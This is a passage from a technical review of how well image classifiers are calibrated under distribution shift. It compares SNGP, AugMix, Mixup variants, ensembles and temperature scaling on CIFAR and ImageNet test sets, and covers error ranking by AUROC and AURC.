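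SNGP lowers confidence by five to six points on all three sets, so its effect carries over in absolute terms. That effect matters less where overconfidence is greater. About six points is more than half of a 10.3% error on ImageNet-C but less than a sixth of a 42.1% error on ImageNet-A.

Pinto and colleagues compared SNGP with a standard wide ResNet on corrupted CIFAR images, before and after temperature scaling. Before scaling, SNGP had a much lower AdaECE on both CIFAR-10-C (11.33% vs. 15.92%) and CIFAR-100-C (10.89% vs. 17.38%). After scaling, its advantage on CIFAR-10-C shrank to 1.28 percentage points, and it was slightly worse on CIFAR-100-C (10.43% vs. 9.94%).

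These SNGP figures need some caution. Scaling hardly changed them, although the fitted temperatures of 1.41 and 1.52 should have lowered confidence noticeably.

### AugMix's original results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C with four architectures. As on ordinary images, they measured the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

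Large gaps therefore get more weight, and the result is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. The table gives averages over the four architectures, in per cent.

| Training | RMS error, CIFAR-10 | RMS error, CIFAR-10-C | Classification error, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 5.7 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

AugMix cut calibration error on corrupted images by 14.5 points and classification error by 16.5 points, so higher accuracy alone could explain the better calibration.

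Mixup was better calibrated on corrupted images than on ordinary ones with all four architectures. A network that is underconfident on ordinary images would show this pattern, because its confidence is closer to its accuracy when accuracy falls. A low calibration error on corrupted images can therefore result from underconfidence on ordinary ones.

On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues divided a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's average ratio from 80.6% to 68.4%. The AugMix network's predictions were also much better calibrated than the standard network's as the corruptions became more severe.

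### From CIFAR-10-C to newly collected photographs

In their CIFAR experiments, Pinto and colleagues test the same networks on both kinds of shift, using the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 as the natural shift. The table gives the results for wide ResNets in per cent, with AdaECE computed after temperature scaling.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy, 10.1 | Accuracy, 10.2 | AdaECE, CIFAR-10-C | AdaECE, 10.1 | AdaECE, 10.2 |
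|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 76.60 | 90.73 | 84.79 | 12.62 | 4.13 | 8.81 |
| Mixup | 81.68 | 91.29 | 86.55 | 7.93 | 4.39 | 7.44 |
| RegMixup | 83.13 | 92.79 | 88.05 | 9.08 | 2.57 | 6.83 |
| SNGP | 78.37 | 90.80 | 84.95 | 11.34 | 4.36 | 8.33 |
| AugMix | 90.02 | 91.60 | 85.90 | 4.56 | 3.23 | 8.33 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 78.32 | 92.17 | 85.59 | 10.31 | 2.60 | 7.50 |

On corrupted images, AugMix is almost seven points more accurate than RegMixup and has half the calibration error. On the new photographs, RegMixup is better on both measures. AugMix still improves on the standard network there, but its accuracy gain is only about one point, compared with 13.4 points on CIFAR-10-C, and it lowers AdaECE by only 0.9 and 0.5 points.

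Adding accuracy to AdaECE, as before, gives a rough estimate of average confidence. On CIFAR-10-C this is 89.2% for the standard network and 94.6% for AugMix. AugMix therefore makes the network more confident on corrupted images, and the better calibration comes entirely from higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, both networks have an average confidence of about 95%. These results show little sign that AugMix lowers the network's confidence on unfamiliar images.

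The ranking of Mixup and RegMixup also reverses. With both ResNet-50s and wide ResNets, Mixup is better calibrated than RegMixup on CIFAR-10-C but worse calibrated on both sets of new photographs. However, Mixup's calibration error of 7.93% may be a mistake, because it is the same before and after scaling with a temperature of 0.73, which would normally change it.

Results on one set of corrupted images do not always hold even on another. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix raised accuracy from 52.54% to 68.15%, but its AdaECE after temperature scaling was 12.15%, worse than the standard network's 9.94%. A poorly fitted temperature may partly explain this, since scaling also made AugMix's calibration slightly worse on ordinary CIFAR-100 images.

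The new photographs are only a mild shift, so these results don't show whether findings on corrupted images carry over to stronger natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found a similar result for accuracy in a larger comparison of ImageNet models. Robustness to changes made by a program was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts, and only training on more diverse data helped on several natural shifts.

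### Similarity between AugMix's alterations and the corruptions

Pinto and colleagues suggest that AugMix does so well on corrupted images because its training augmentations, though not identical to the test corruptions, prepare the network for similar changes. AugMix's developers had tried to prevent this by removing operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness, and by using no noise or blur.

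Removing the overlapping operations may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of alteration each, then tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Networks trained on geometric alterations did much better than a standard network, while those trained on colour changes did no better. This is again probably because overlaid, slightly shifted copies of a picture look blurred. On ImageNet-C, motion blur is one of the corruptions on which AugMix helps most, lowering the error relative to AlexNet from 84% to 66%.

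Mintun and colleagues then measured this similarity. They used the last hidden layer of a trained network, $\hat f$, to describe an alteration $t$ by the average change it makes to an image's features. The distance between a training method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest alteration that the method produces:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\bigr], \qquad d = \min_{a}\,\bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\bigr\rVert$$

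Here $a$ runs over 100,000 sampled training alterations and $c$ over samples of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest alteration, not the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. When the researchers trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it.

They applied the measure to all 512 combinations of nine AugMix operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, smaller distances were associated with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. An operation that inverts bright pixels, for example, brought the training images closer to impulse noise, which also inserts bright pixels.

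This is good evidence that similarity matters, but it does not show how much of AugMix's advantage depends on it. To find out, Mintun and colleagues built new test sets, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions far from the original ones by this measure. Methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on these sets, though some still beat a standard network.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports calibration results for these sets. On CIFAR-10, AugMix lowered the RMS calibration error from 22.7% to 9.4% on the original corruptions and from 22.4% to 12.6% on the new ones, which are unlike the originals. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the error from 31.2% to 18.8% on the original corruptions and from 30.9% to 22.5% on the new ones. Its calibration advantage was therefore 26% smaller on the new corruptions for CIFAR-10 and 32% smaller for CIFAR-100. Its advantage in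 classification error shrank by similar amounts, 29% and 26%.

By this estimate, similarity to the usual corruptions explains between a quarter and a third of AugMix's advantage on the CIFAR sets. The rest reflects broader robustness, but possibly only to changes in pixels, because the new corruptions are also generated by a program. A new photograph of a cat differs from the training photographs in other ways.

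### Corrupted images and ImageNet-R with the same networks

*PixMix* also reports calibration on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, so results on corrupted images can be compared directly with results on one of the two natural test sets. Its method mixes training images with fractals and with synthetic pictures that strongly activate particular neurons, and keeps the original labels. To compare methods, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for another 90 passes through ImageNet with each one. They left out AugMix's consistency penalty, which needs at least three times the memory.

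The table gives RMS calibration error in per cent, and there is no mention of temperature scaling in the procedure. CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each picture covers. "Stylised images" means training partly on photographs that a program has repainted in other styles.

| Training | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
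|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Mixup | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 44.6 |
| CutMix | 6.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 43.5 |
| AugMix, no penalty | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| Stylised images | 4.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 16.2 |
| PixMix | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 11.0 |

AugMix's benefit does carry over to ImageNet-R. It reduced calibration error by 2.8 points on ImageNet-C and by 6.5 on ImageNet-R, where accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. Pinto and colleagues also found AugMix better calibrated than a standard network on ImageNet-R, though by a much smaller margin. Both studies found a benefit, but its size is uncertain because they used different training procedures and measures.

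Mixup's improvement in calibration on ImageNet-C seems not to carry over to ImageNet-R, where it more than doubled the calibration error. If every bin were overconfident by the same amount, the network's average confidence would be 82% on images it classifies with 38% accuracy. The increase in error conflicts with two other studies, in which Mixup reduced an unscaled ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet-R by more than five points.

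CutMix has almost the same problem, and it is the only other method in the table that mixes labels. The cause could be an interaction between mixed labels and the ImageNet-R scoring method, or an error in the evaluation. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence against Mixup.

Training on noise shows a milder form of the same reversal. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method that adds noise chosen to mislead the network during training. It lowered the calibration error on ImageNet-C from 12.0% to 10.3% but raised it on ImageNet-R from 19.7% to 22.9%. Simple speckle noise had a similar but smaller effect, with errors of 11.6% on ImageNet-C and 20.9% on ImageNet-R. Noise is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the training resembled part of that test, but it did not help with the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R.

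## Combining ensembles, SNGP and data augmentation

Ensembling, SNGP and Mixup tend to lower a network's confidence. Combining two of them improves calibration while the network is overconfident, but harms it once confidence falls below accuracy. AugMix is easier to combine with the others because it works mostly by raising accuracy. Nearly all the evidence comes from CIFAR images and ImageNet-C.

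### Ensembles of Mixup-trained networks

Mixup and ensembling can each improve the calibration of a standard network, but Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that using both together can harm calibration on ordinary images. They trained wide ResNets with $\alpha = 1$ and averaged four of them. The table gives their results in per cent, including those for CAMixup, their variant of Mixup.

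| Training of the four networks | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.78 | 9.8 | 76.80 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 54.1 |
| Mixup | 6.15 | 8.0 | 83.33 | 9.42 | 8.9 | 61.02 |
| CAMixup | 1.92 | 4.4 | 83.01 | 5.22 | 8.6 | 59.18 |
| AugMix | 0.59 | 3.3 | 89.50 | 5.13 | 6.7 | 68.21 |
| AugMix and Mixup | 2.71 | 4.3 | 90.03 | 6.86 | 7.6 | 69.31 |
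| AugMix and CAMixup | 1.89 | 4.7 | 89.94 | 5.29 | 5.9 | 69.19 |

The Mixup ensemble classified 97.11% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its average confidence was only about 91%, assuming it was underconfident in every bin. Soft labels had already lowered each network's confidence, and averaging the predictions lowered the ensemble's confidence further on images where the networks disagreed.

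Wen and colleagues argue that soft labels help a single network because it has no other way to express uncertainty. An ensemble already expresses uncertainty through disagreement, so the soft labels may be unnecessary. To test this explanation, they tried label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of each label from the correct class to the others without changing the image. Label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10, especially when the share was 20% or more.

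AugMix doesn't soften labels, and the ensemble of AugMix networks has the lowest ECE on both ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, however, its ECE is 5.13%, compared with 2.1% for the standard ensemble. The cause is unclear. AugMix hardly changed ECE on the same images (2.96% with AugMix, 2.8% without) in BatchEnsemble, a more efficient kind of ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Each member multiplies the shared weight matrices, entry by entry, by a simple matrix of its own.

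The harm from Mixup was much smaller on ImageNet. With a BatchEnsemble of four ResNet-50s, Mixup raised ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

### How CAMixup chooses which classes to mix

CAMixup, short for confidence-adjusted Mixup, applies Mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, it computes the network's accuracy and average confidence for each class on held-out images. During the next pass, it mixes images of class $i$ only if

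$$\text{acc}(C_i) \le \text{conf}(C_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the set of held-out images from that class. Suppose a network is right on 90% of cats with average confidence 0.95, and on 98% of ships with average confidence 0.96. CAMixup then mixes the cats and leaves the ships alone. In a BatchEnsemble trained on CIFAR-10 for 250 passes, it mixed cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes, but cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

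For BatchEnsemble, CAMixup removed the calibration error that Mixup had added. ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 1.8% without Mixup, 6.4% with Mixup and 1.2% with CAMixup, which kept nearly all of Mixup's gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 2.8%, 9.7% and 2.3%.

CAMixup only partly repairs the calibration of deep ensembles. Its ECE is still more than twice that of the standard ensemble on both sets of ordinary images. Wen and colleagues suggest that Mixup damages deep ensembles more than BatchEnsemble, but in their results the ECE with Mixup is slightly lower for deep ensembles. Another possible reason is that the members of a deep ensemble train separately. CAMixup would then bring each network close to calibration on its own, and averaging calibrated networks produces underconfidence.

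CAMixup also treats all images of a class alike, although some are easier to classify than others. Wen and colleagues tried a version that mixes individual images according to how often the network has "forgotten" them, that is, classified them correctly and later misclassified them. This improved most results on CIFAR-10, but they could not reproduce the improvement on CIFAR-100.

### Fitting a temperature after averaging

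Rahaman and Thiery found the same underconfidence in Mixup ensembles and corrected it by fitting a single temperature to the averaged probabilities. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so scaling raised the ensemble's confidence.

Most of their tests used 30 networks trained with $\alpha = 1$ on small sets of images. Plain averaging improved NLL and the Brier score but seriously worsened ECE. Fitting a temperature afterwards restored good calibration and kept the other improvements. Applying one shared temperature to every network before averaging worked about as well, provided they chose that temperature to calibrate the average rather than the individual networks.

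The order matters even without Mixup. Rahaman and Thiery showed this with networks trained on the full CIFAR-100 training set:

| Procedure | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
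| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

The repair also worked on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, using networks trained with Mixup on 1,000 images. Averaging the networks' predictions raised ECE from 6.57% to 15.13%, and temperature scaling then lowered it to 1.65%. The ensemble was therefore underconfident even on noisy images before scaling.

This success may not extend to natural shifts. If a Mixup ensemble is underconfident on ordinary photographs but overconfident on paintings, a temperature fitted on photographs will raise its confidence on paintings too and worsen its calibration there.

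### Why underconfidence can look like robustness

A calibrated network might have 95% accuracy and 95% average confidence on ordinary images. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 87%, it becomes overconfident by 12 points. Suppose a second network has the same accuracy but is 8 points less confident on every image. It is underconfident by 8 points on ordinary images and overconfident by only 4 after the shift. The second network looks more robust, although the shift lowered accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 8 points in both networks.

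More generally, let $\Delta$ be the number of points by which a shift increases confidence minus accuracy, and let $u$ be a network's underconfidence on ordinary images. If the gaps have the same sign in all bins, the calibration error after the shift is $|\Delta - u|$, compared with $\Delta$ for a network that started out calibrated. Underconfidence therefore looks like an improvement whenever

$$0 < u < 2\Delta.$$

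Pinto and colleagues' temperature-scaled standard network was overconfident by about 13.6 points on ImageNet-R. A similar network could be underconfident by up to about 27 points on ordinary photographs and still appear better calibrated on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, where almost every answer is wrong, nearly any reduction in confidence would look like an improvement. Results on these sets are therefore hard to interpret without the ECE on ordinary photographs.

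Wen and colleagues make this kind of argument for Mixup ensembles, saying that underconfidence is not a problem under shift because models become overconfident there. Their results for deep ensembles do not fully support this. On CIFAR-10-C, CAMixup cut the Mixup ensemble's ECE from 8.0% to 4.4% with almost the same accuracy. CAMixup mixes fewer images, which should raise confidence, so the Mixup ensemble was probably still underconfident on many of the corrupted images.

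Single networks trained with strong mixing can also be poorly calibrated on corrupted images. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports an ECE of 20.76% on CIFAR-10-C for NoisyMix, a training method based on Mixup. Modifying the training procedure reduced this to 7.77% and changed accuracy on the corrupted images by only 0.25 points. In the same experiments, stronger mixing could raise calibration error substantially.

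### Ensembles of SNGP networks

SNGP networks are already close to calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images, so ensembling can make them underconfident too. The table compares single ResNet-50s with ensembles, with the single-network result first in each cell and ECE in per cent. The first two rows come from Liu and colleagues, and the last two from Fortuin and colleagues, who combined SNGP with a model of label noise to make HetSNGP.

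| Networks | Ordinary ECE | Ordinary NLL | ImageNet-C ECE | ImageNet-C NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.2 → 1.7 | 0.939 → 0.857 | 10.3 → 4.7 | 3.21 → 2.82 |
| SNGP | 1.3 → 3.9 | 0.93 → 0.851 | 4.5 → 5.0 | 3.03 → 2.77 |
| Label noise only | 3.3 → 1.5 | 0.912 → 0.790 | 11.1 → 4.8 | 3.20 → 2.93 |
| HetSNGP | 3.3 → 2.8 | 0.927 → 0.798 | 8.5 → 4.4 | 3.00 → 2.75 |

Ensembling tripled SNGP's ECE on ordinary images, from 1.3% to 3.9% (0.013 to 0.039 as Liu and colleagues report it). The ensemble must have been underconfident on average, because its accuracy was 78.1% and its average confidence was at most 77.4%. A single SNGP network had 76.1% accuracy, and its average confidence could exceed that by no more than its ECE of 1.3%. Averaging probabilities can't raise this limit. Ensembling still improved the NLL.

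On ImageNet-C, a single SNGP model has lower ECE than a standard network, but this advantage disappears with ensembling, although SNGP still lowers the ensemble's NLL slightly. A single HetSNGP model is worse calibrated than a single SNGP model but benefits more from ensembling. The HetSNGP ensemble has the best results of the four ensembles, with 45.8% accuracy compared with 44.9% for the other three.

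These results need some caution. Fortuin and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat their ensembles and estimate random variation. Their figures for standard and SNGP ensembles are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm them. Fortuin and colleagues also give the ensemble size as four, while Liu and colleagues give it as ten.

### SNGP with AugMix and with dropout

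Liu and colleagues tried more combinations on CIFAR images with wide ResNets. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.8 | 15.3 | 10.7 | 25.8 |
| Standard, ensemble | 1.1 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| Standard, Monte Carlo dropout | 1.3 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard, AugMix | 1.4 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| SNGP | 1.7 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
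| SNGP, ensemble | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| SNGP, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.9 | 5.5 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| SNGP, AugMix | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.4 |

On CIFAR-10, SNGP improved every method it was combined with, on both ordinary and corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, ensembling hardly changed SNGP's ECE, but adding dropout more than quadrupled it on ordinary images. Accuracy stayed at 80.3%, so the increase came from a change in confidence, which SNGP and dropout together most likely lowered too far. These figures contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that combining SNGP with dropout or deep ensembles improves all their measures.

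Spectral normalisation again contributed little. Ensembles with only the Gaussian-process layer had an ECE of 4.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 6.5% on CIFAR-100-C, almost the same as SNGP ensembles. The dropout problem also appeared when only this layer was used, with an ECE of 12.6% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images.

AugMix and SNGP complement each other because AugMix improves accuracy on corrupted images and SNGP improves calibration. AugMix raised SNGP's accuracy from 79.3% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.3% to 66.4% on CIFAR-100-C. SNGP roughly halved the ECE of AugMix networks on CIFAR-100, with and without corruption, at the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, the combination was slightly worse calibrated than SNGP alone. Liu and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency penalty because it brought no significant further improvement.

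Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of adding AugMix to SNGP in terms of distance. Spectral normalisation only controls distances between pixel values, whereas AugMix trains the network to ignore unimportant changes, such as a small rotation, which makes distances near the training images more meaningful. They expect this to work when test images lie close to altered training images, as they do in CIFAR-10-C but probably not in ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R.

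### A different augmentation for each member

In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) tried to make an ensemble's members more varied by altering each member's training images to a different degree. They trained BatchEnsembles of four members, with AugMix strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4. For comparison, they trained an ensemble with strength 3 for every member.

Varying the strength lowered ECE from 4.39% to 4.30% on CIFAR-10-C and from 10.7% to 10.2% on CIFAR-100-C. These differences are small, and Stickland and Murray give no estimate of random variation. The average strength also differed (2.5 for the varied ensemble and 3 for the uniform one), so variety may not be the only cause.

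Two other kinds of alteration gave larger differences. One adds small changes to the image, chosen to increase the training loss. Varying their strength lowered ECE from 14.3% to 13.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 19.9% to 18.9% on CIFAR-100-C. The other randomly skips some of the network's layers during training. Varying the skipping lowered ECE from 28.7% to 24.7% on CIFAR-100-C, but a BatchEnsemble without skipping had an ECE of 19.9%.

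Stickland and Murray also found that it helps to leave some training images unaltered, as RegMixup does. Leaving 12.5% of images unaltered lowered the AugMix ensemble's ECE on ordinary held-out images from 1.38% to 1.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.07% to 4.47% on CIFAR-100. On corrupted images, ECE rose slightly on CIFAR-10-C and fell on CIFAR-100-C.

### Combinations tested on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

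None of these experiments with ensembles of Mixup, AugMix, SNGP or HetSNGP networks includes ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. Pinto and colleagues used both datasets but tested each method separately. Two combinations have calibration results on both datasets, but they are single networks. One is HetSNGP, and the other is RegMixup with mixing that depends on how similar the two images are.

Fortuin and colleagues suggest combining HetSNGP with the subnetworks of MIMO, but they tested MIMO only on its own. On ImageNet-R, MIMO had better accuracy than a standard network (24.5% vs. 22.9%) and better NLL (5.851 vs. 5.907), but slightly worse ECE (24.8% vs. 23.9%). The pattern was the same on ImageNet-A. It is therefore doubtful whether adding MIMO to HetSNGP would improve calibration.

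*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is a larger combination that adds BatchEnsemble, a Gaussian-process output layer and a model of label noise to pretrained vision transformers. Its test sets for covariate shift include ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The models have up to a billion parameters and were trained on up to four billion examples, so comparing them with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can't isolate the effect of combining methods.

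The separate results for a ResNet-50 allow a rough estimate of the combined effect. Without temperature scaling, SNGP lowered ECE on ImageNet-A by 6.5 points in the study by Fortuin and colleagues, and an ensemble lowered it by 0.7 points in the study by Pinto and colleagues. If these effects added up, an SNGP ensemble would still have an ECE of about 35% on ImageNet-A. The same calculation gives about 14% on ImageNet-R. The effects did not add up on ImageNet-C, but much more overconfidence remains on ImageNet-A, so combining the methods is less likely to make the model underconfident there.

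## Whether low confidence picks out the errors

A user can filter out doubtful answers by setting a confidence threshold and rejecting every answer below it. This works well only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration error does not measure that, and a method can improve calibration while making errors harder to find.

### AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

For error ranking, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If $R$ is the set of right answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $\hat p$ the confidence, then

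$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[\hat p_i > \hat p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat p_i = \hat p_j]\Bigr).$$

A perfect ranking scores 100%, and confidence that carries no information about errors scores 50%.

The risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes with the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

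Two imaginary classifiers each get 70 of 100 images right. Classifier A always has confidence 0.7. Classifier B has confidence 0.9 on 50 images, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.5 on the other 50, of which it gets 25 right.

| Classifier | ECE | AUROC | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| B | 0 | 74% | 10% |

A classifier can also rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy that has confidence 0.52 on every right answer and 0.51 on every wrong one has an ECE of about 43%. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) explains that these goals conflict because good calibration requires right and wrong answers to be mixed in the correct proportions at each confidence level, whereas good ranking requires them to be separated.

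Temperature scaling has little effect on how images rank by confidence. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), it has none, but that is strictly true only with two classes. With three classes, logits of 3, 0 and 0 give confidence 0.909, and logits of 2, 0 and −10 give 0.881. At $T = 2$ the confidences are 0.691 and 0.730, so the order reverses. Such swaps should mostly involve images with similar confidence. A method therefore can't raise its AUROC much just by lowering confidence everywhere, although that may improve its ECE.

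### Error ranking on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

No one appears to have published a test of error ranking on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R for deep ensembles, SNGP, AugMix or Mixup. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested ordinary confidence on both sets with single pretrained networks. The table gives AUROC in per cent for three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B4 and ConvNeXt-B) and three transformers.

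| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 55.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 62.4 |
| Swin-B | 86.1 | 82.0 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1 | 83.7 | 69.8 |
| DINOv2 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 72.9 |

On ImageNet-R, AUROC falls by only three to five points. Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold still removes many of the errors, even if confidence on paintings and toys may be far too high.

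On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50's confidence is only slightly better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. This may be because the dataset was filtered to keep photographs that other ResNet-50s misclassified, and a new ResNet-50 probably classifies these correctly mostly by small margins. The other architectures share fewer of those ResNet-50s' errors, and their confidence is better at separating right from wrong answers.

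Shin and Kim mainly report excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, and they describe it as comparable across networks of different accuracy. That doesn't hold on ImageNet-A. For a network with accuracy $a$, a random ranking has an AURC of $1-a$ and a perfect ranking has $1-a+a\ln a$, so the excess for a random ranking is

$$a\,\ln\frac{1}{a}.$$

A random ranking has an excess AURC of 37% at 36% accuracy but only 13% at 4% accuracy. The ResNet-50's excess AURC is almost the same on ImageNet-R (12.7%) as on ImageNet-A (13.0%), although its ranking is good on ImageNet-R and nearly random on ImageNet-A. AUROC is therefore the safer measure here.

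Shin and Kim also tested whether distance from the training data helps to find errors, which is relevant to the idea behind SNGP. For the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure, had an AUROC of 75.4% on ImageNet-R and 41.1% on ImageNet-A, worse than confidence on both sets. Their method, CANARY, combines confidence with the distance to correctly classified training images of the predicted class, after removing the main directions of variation. It raised the ResNet-50's AUROC by 0.6 points on ImageNet-R and 0.3 on ImageNet-A. The largest gains, with EfficientNet-B4, were 2.8 and 1.6 points.

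SNGP trains its features to reflect distance, so it might do better than these add-ons to finished networks. But it would probably share a weakness that Shin and Kim acknowledge in CANARY, which cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class.

### A few hundred right answers on ImageNet-A

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is imprecise when either group is small. If the ranking is close to random, its standard error is

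$$\sqrt{\frac{n_R + n_W + 1}{12\,n_R\,n_W}},$$

where $n_R$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The accuracies that Pinto and colleagues report would give these standard errors on ImageNet-A:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Right answers out of 7,500 | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 2.11 | 158 | 2.3 |
| Standard network | 2.76 | 207 | 2.0 |
| RegMixup | 5.96 | 447 | 1.4 |

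Assuming independent errors, the ensemble's AUROC on ImageNet-A would have to differ from the standard network's by about six points to be clearly distinguishable. On ImageNet-R, with about 10,900 right answers, the standard error is less than half a point. Each method would also get a different set of ImageNet-A images right, so a difference in AUROC could partly reflect which images those are.

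Wrong labels can also distort the results. If 6% of the labels are wrong and a network correctly identifies the object in half of those images, about 225 correct answers count as errors. These are only 3% of all errors, so AUROC would change little. But if the network assigns them high confidence, they could account for most of the errors at the low-coverage end of the risk–coverage curve, where a cautious user would set the threshold.

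### RegMixup and SURE

The best evidence on RegMixup comes from tests on smaller images. *SURE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a standard network in 14 combinations of architecture and dataset. RegMixup raised accuracy in all 14 and improved AURC in 13, but it lowered AUROC in six. AURC depends on how many errors a network makes as well as how well it ranks them, so it can improve even when the ranking gets worse.

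SURE trains with the ordinary loss, the RegMixup loss and a loss that raises confidence on training images the network has more often classified correctly. It replaces the output layer with one that compares only the directions of feature vectors. It also uses sharpness-aware minimisation and averages the weights over later training passes, both of which steer training towards weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. The table gives results for a wide ResNet, in per cent.

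| Images | Measure | Standard network | RegMixup | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 92.19 | 93.10 | 96.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | AURC | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 88.21 | 87.70 | 90.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | AURC | 5.30 | 4.70 | 3.21 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AUROC | 86.78 | 87.38 | 88.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AURC | 10.80 | 9.60 | 7.41 |

On CIFAR-100, RegMixup is slightly worse than the standard network at ranking errors, with an AUROC half a point lower. Pinto and colleagues found that, with the same kind of network and images, RegMixup more than halved calibration error both before and after temperature scaling. Its much better calibration therefore did not make errors easier to find.

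The weight on the RegMixup loss matters too. The supplement to *SURE* reports tuning experiments with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With a weight of 1, the value Pinto and colleagues use, the network was more accurate than the standard one (95.96% compared with 95.41%) but had a worse AURC (0.70% compared with 0.49%), although the AURC varied a lot between runs. Li, Chen and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

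Much of SURE's better ranking may come from parts other than RegMixup. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, weight averaging alone raised AUROC from 87.00% to 88.55%, while the full method reached 88.73%. Removing RegMixup from SURE lowered accuracy from 80.49% to 78.24%, but AUROC only from 88.73% to 88.14%.

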